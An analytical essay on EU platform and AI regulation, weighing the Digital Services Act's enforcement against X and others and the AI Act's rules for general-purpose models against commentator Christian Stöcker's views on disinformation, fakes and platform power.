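On 5 December 2025, eighteen months after that interview, the Commission fined X 120 million euros. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, this was the first decision to find a breach of the DSA, and it came almost two years after the Commission had opened proceedings. The Commission objected to the blue tick, which misled users about who was behind an account, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and the obstacles X put in the way of researchers who wanted public data. According to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*, X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the tick and 90 to submit a plan for the rest.

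Two of these findings match complaints Stöcker made, about the tick in 2022 and about data in 2024. In October 2025, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025), the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta, like X, were giving researchers too little access to data, and that Meta made it too hard to report illegal content or challenge its decisions. Later that month, the rules under which vetted researchers can apply for internal data took effect. Researchers can therefore now use the part of the law that Stöcker missed most in 2024, although the right to apply does not yet let them see what appears in anyone's feed.

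The fine on X did not address ranking, Stöcker's main concern. In *€120 Million Fine for X Sends a Political Signal*, the Green MEP Geese (2025) called it an important start but said the central lever of manipulation would remain untouched until the Commission ruled on the algorithms. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) reported that it had extended its investigation of X's recommender systems and had preliminarily found TikTok's addictive design in breach of the DSA. It was also investigating how X had deployed the AI tool Grok.

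The Commission has since fined the marketplace AliExpress 550 million euros for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal and unsafe goods. This shows that it will impose large fines under the risk rules. But it is much easier to show that a toy is unsafe than that a feed has damaged public debate. In August 2026 the Commission also brought ChatGPT and two other services under stricter supervision, according to taz's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026).

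### Censorship, symbolism and American pressure

The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the fine on X as an attack on "the American people by foreign governments". The European Conservative quoted him with approval in an article about Brussels's "war against free speech". Keller (2025), in *The EU's Fine Against X is Not About Speech or 'Censorship'*, replied that the Commission was merely enforcing ordinary and rather boring requirements. Keller is right about this decision, because X can comply with all of it without deleting any posts.

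The risk rules are harder to defend against the charge. Harm to civic discourse is vague, and a company that fears a fine may suppress lawful posts without any official ordering it to. The text offers some protection, because the duties concern a service's design and companies must consider freedom of expression when choosing their measures. How much this protects users will depend on what the Commission demands in its cases on ranking.

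Stöcker would presumably answer that nobody has a right to reach. This works against people who demand that a platform promote them, but less well when the state is behind the demotion. If the feed largely determines what people see, as his own account of ranking holds, an official who can have true or false claims moved down it has much of the power of a censor. To be consistent, his rule that regulators should not use truth as a criterion has to cover ranking as well as deletion, but he has not said whether it does.

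In a lecture in May 2025, Johanna Rinceanu warned that the DSA was pushing platforms into the role of a "private parallel justice system", according to the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *Digital Services Act*. Stöcker was less worried about platforms' role in 2017, when he wrote that they may set stricter standards for what they publish than the law requires, much as owners decide what happens on their premises. The DSA takes a middle course, since it lets platforms decide but requires them to give reasons and allow appeals.

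Other critics find the enforcement too weak. SWP (2026), a German foreign policy institute, pointed to unclear legal terms and to regulators with far fewer resources than the companies, a similar point to the one Stöcker makes with his monster truck image. It recommended an independent European digital supervisor. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) saw the fine as real enforcement that the EU was afraid to call a success. The Commission did not help its case by withholding its decision on X. The document became public only when the Republican-led judiciary committee of the US House of Representatives released it, as Fabbri (2026) noted in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

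American pressure has led some to advise against enforcing the DSA for now. Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Symbolic Regulation* (2025) made this argument and described how some US legislators were considering huge damages claims against companies that did not abide by the First Amendment. But as Stöcker's complaints make plain, delay leaves researchers without data and unlawful posts online. The EU has not taken the advice. n-tv's *Brüssel will "obszöne Macht" der US-Tech-Milliardäre zerschlagen* (September 2026) reported that the EU was standing by its digital laws despite Trump's tariff threats and that more rules would soon follow.

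## The AI Act, foundation models and the power of a few firms

Most of what Stöcker has said about AI concerns fakes and how to label them. In 2017 the Bundestag committee asked him about social bots, automated accounts that pose as people, and whether it was enough for parties to promise not to use them in campaigns. Stöcker replied that he saw no reason not to have a legal duty to label automated content. He expected little resistance from companies with honest uses, such as customer service chatbots. He doubted that people running large numbers of bots for propaganda would comply, but thought the duty might give authorities and platforms a firmer legal basis for tracing who was behind a bot.

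### Recycled footage and AI fakes

By 2024 anyone could generate convincing pictures and voices, and the interviewer from ZEVEDI asked whether this had measurably increased the number of fakes. Stöcker cited the Iranian drone and missile attack on Israel that April. Videos with many millions of views presented scenes from computer games, or real footage from another place or year, as the outbreak of a third world war. He said he was not drawing on a representative study, but his impression was that such recycled material was still more common than AI fakes because it already exists and people are easily fooled by it.

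Stöcker firmly expected AI fakes to multiply, because making one more costs almost nothing. He also expected people to release well-made fakes when there was little time to check them, and gave two examples from 2023. During the campaign for mayor of Chicago, a forged recording circulated in which a candidate seemed to say that the police used to shoot many people and nobody minded. A few months later, AI-generated pictures of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on X, with help from the Russian broadcaster RT, and the two biggest American stock indices dipped. He pointed out that anyone who knew the timing in advance could have made a lot of money.

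Both examples show that such fakes are possible, but not that they did much lasting damage. Paul Vallas, the Chicago candidate, still won the most votes in the first round and lost the run-off weeks later. Stöcker called the dip in share prices substantial, but the S&P 500 fell by only about 0.3 per cent and recovered within minutes.

### What the marking duty can catch

Under the AI Act, companies that provide AI systems that generate text, pictures, sound or video have had to mark the output of new systems since 2 August 2026 and of older ones since 2 December. People who use such systems professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

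This partly avoids the problem Stöcker saw in 2017, because the main duty falls on the company that makes the tool. If a propagandist uses a commercial image generator, the picture is marked automatically. They can still try to remove the mark, or run a freely available model on their own computer with the marking switched off. The duty should therefore work well against careless fakers but poorly against determined ones.

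The labelling duty does nothing about the recycled footage that Stöcker thought was more common. A real video of an old explosion needs no label because no AI produced it, and labels on AI content could make unlabelled videos look more trustworthy than they are. The duty also doesn't cover much of what worried him about bots in 2017. He believed that paid people wrote most of the propaganda and that bots then multiplied it, making it look popular. Text written by people doesn't count as AI-generated when a simple program reposts it.

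Stöcker told ZEVEDI that technical marking was sensible but only one tool among several, and that making people more vigilant would work faster and better. He relies heavily on schools to do this, although he called it hellishly difficult to get new material into Germany's federal education system. Schools also can't reach the people in conspiracy-minded Telegram groups, who in his experience tend to be over 50.

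### The dispute of autumn 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal classified AI systems by their use, and models with thousands of uses did not fit properly into that scheme. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore proposed separate duties for these foundation models. According to bmt.eu's summary, Parliament's draft defined them as systems trained on extensive data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

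The European Parliament wanted to require providers, before they released a foundation model, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, fundamental rights and democracy, check the quality of their training data and register the model in an EU database. These duties would have applied regardless of how customers later used the model. Providers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used for training.

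Negotiations stalled on 10 November 2023, when Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). In a joint paper, the three governments objected to untested legislation and proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation, in which companies would follow a code of conduct, at first with no penalties for breaking it.

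In a lecture that December, the law professor Schwartmann (2023) set out the main arguments for leaving the models themselves unregulated: the maker of a hammer is not responsible if somebody commits murder with it, rules for models do not fit a law that regulates uses, and nobody can train a foundation model so that it never produces anything unlawful.

The point about uses is the best of these, because the Act had to add a second classification system for models. The fact that no model can be trained perfectly is a good reason not to demand a guarantee, but a provider can still test a model and document its faults. The hammer comparison is the least convincing. A carpenter can see everything that matters about a hammer, whereas a small company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data and may not know how the model fails. If the provider owes it no information,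 the company is legally responsible but lacks the means to meet that responsibility. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also opposed the exemption, warning in a joint statement that legal uncertainty would unsettle citizens and companies.

The governments' position followed a good deal of lobbying. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) reported that OpenAI had tried to keep its general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category while its chief executive toured the world's capitals. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, corporate interests accounted for 66 per cent of meetings on AI involving members of the European Parliament in 2023, up from 56 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and for 86 per cent of those held by senior Commission officials that year.

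Such figures show who was heard, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. In Paris and Berlin, the most influential lobbying probably came from much smaller companies, the start-ups Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had put Cédric O, a former French digital minister with access to President Macron, in charge of its EU relations. According to Social Europe, O played a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models. He also helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

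### The December compromise

On 7 December, while negotiations were still under way, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a Science Media Center (2023) briefing that the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models, probably based on a Spanish proposal of 28 November. Schwartmann and Köhler write in *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt* that the future of the law looked secure after almost three days of talks.

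The final text imposed binding duties, as Parliament had wanted, though for most models they were lighter than it had sought. It also included the code that the three governments had wanted, but as a way for companies to show that they meet their legal duties. A provider that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply with the law. The text also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

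Besides their duties on documentation, copyright and training data, providers must now give information to companies that build on their models. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must also protect the models against theft and test them by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate of this number is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters thus needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations if it is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it is trained on 20 trillion, which is above it. The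 provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because many businesses use them.

Computing power is easy to measure in advance but only loosely related to harm. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation, and even a modest model can forge a mayoral candidate's voice. The Act's recitals mention the spread of false content as a possible systemic risk, and signatories to the code are asked to assess harmful manipulation. But a provider whose model is below the threshold has no general duty to examine either risk.

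In January 2024, while the German government was still hesitating to approve the AI Act compromise, KI Bundesverband (2024), the association of German AI companies, criticised the Act's definition of AI. But it also asked whether the compromise's failure might do more damage, since European elections were coming and companies could face months of uncertainty.

### What Stöcker's position probably is

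Stöcker called for AI rules before this dispute began. According to the subtitle of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Stöcker, 2023), his SPIEGEL column of 19 March, we urgently need "Robotergesetze", or robot laws. Germans also use this word for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which are built into the machines, so the subtitle doesn't show whether he wanted duties for model providers. Five years earlier, he had praised slowness in digital regulation in *Regulierung im Digitalen* (Stöcker, 2018), again judging by the headline.

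His parliamentary answers and the ZEVEDI interview do not cover the 2023 dispute, the lobbying around it or the later moves to loosen the Act. His general views suggest that he would have disliked the three governments' proposal of a penalty-free code for AI companies. He was willing to let a press code count in ranking only if breaches were strictly punished. But he was discussing the press, and he might think differently about a technology whose risks were less well understood.

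The loosening has continued since. In October 2025, Germany's federal government proposed deleting the Act's separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, arguing that the assessment under data protection law was enough. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *KI Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich* describes an industry working to weaken newly passed EU laws before they fully apply. It also reports that in the United States the industry raised over 125 million dollars within a few months to support politicians who would block regulation.

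### Why he wants to constrain dominant firms

Stöcker wants to constrain technology companies mainly because they control what people see. Editors used to decide what reached the public, but he told ZEVEDI that they lost this power to search engines, social networks and video platforms 15 to 20 years ago. The companies' terms of use can also forbid research that would reveal this control to outsiders.

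He does not expect the market to correct the problem, because falsehoods can be profitable. In 2017 he cited a young Macedonian who told the Associated Press that fake pro-Trump news sites had brought in thousands of dollars a month. Advertisers pay for attention, and a network that holds it with invented outrage loses nothing unless users or advertisers leave. Leaving is hard when everyone else stays, as his account of politicians and journalists on X illustrates. He also does not trust the companies to police themselves, after seeing them clear plainly illegal posts.

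The authorities are meant to step in at this point, but Stöcker compared the platforms to a monster truck rolling through public life while far too small policemen stand beside it, waving their arms. He thinks politicians are wrong to wait for things to settle down, because the acceleration will not stop. In the subtitle of his book *Das Experiment sind wir*, he similarly argues that we must learn to steer this acceleration.

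Stöcker's remedies are modest for such a bleak diagnosis. He wants access to data, reachable contacts, better enforcement and education, and in 2022 he added the ideal of a publicly funded network. In the ZEVEDI interview he did not propose breaking companies up or mention the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that aims to keep markets open to rivals of the largest platforms. The measures he named would make powerful companies more accountable but leave most of their power intact. The same is true of the AI Act, which restricts what a provider may do with a model but does not limit the provider's market share.

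### The burden on European developers

Critics of the AI Act reply that it strengthens the companies it is supposed to restrain. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small firm as for a large one. If lawyers and documentation cost 200,000 euros, that is a tenth of the revenue of a company that takes in two million euros, but a negligible share of Google's. Kilian (2026), writing for KI Bundesverband, told the Bundestag that companies affected by the Act often had neither a large compliance budget nor a legal department.

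Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* goes further and argues that the law seems designed to put Europe further behind. In 2024, American companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three. The Act's duties for such models began only in August 2025, so they can't have directly caused that gap, though fear of them may have put off some investors. Europe also has less venture capital and less computing power.

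Karsten Wildberger (2026), Germany's digital minister, told the Bundestag about a founder from Munich whose AI made production up to 20 per cent more efficient. He said her first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and implementation simpler. This is weak evidence against the AI Act in particular, because the Act's high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply and would usually not cover software that only improves efficiency.

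The objection is much stronger against the high-risk rules than against those for foundation models. At a Science Media Center (2024) briefing, an expert said that compliance costs were a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies. They were no problem for large companies, nor typically for start-ups developing advanced foundation models, because development is so expensive anyway. The expert also criticised the Act for adding a second layer of rules in fields such as medical devices and lending without fitting it properly to the existing rules. Cutting that duplication would help small firms without weakening any duty on the largest model providers.

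Stöcker did not address these costs in his parliamentary answers or the ZEVEDI interview. He came closest in 2017, when he remarked that honest companies would hardly mind labelling their chatbots, which is plausible for a label but not for a full conformity assessment. His argument about power could serve as a reply, since it justifies strict duties mainly for companies too big for anyone else to check. The DSA follows this principle by reserving its heaviest duties for the largest services, and the computing threshold does something similar for models. The high-risk rules follow it much less closely. They give small companies some relief on paperwork and fees, but a ten-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications must still meet essentially the same requirements as Microsoft.
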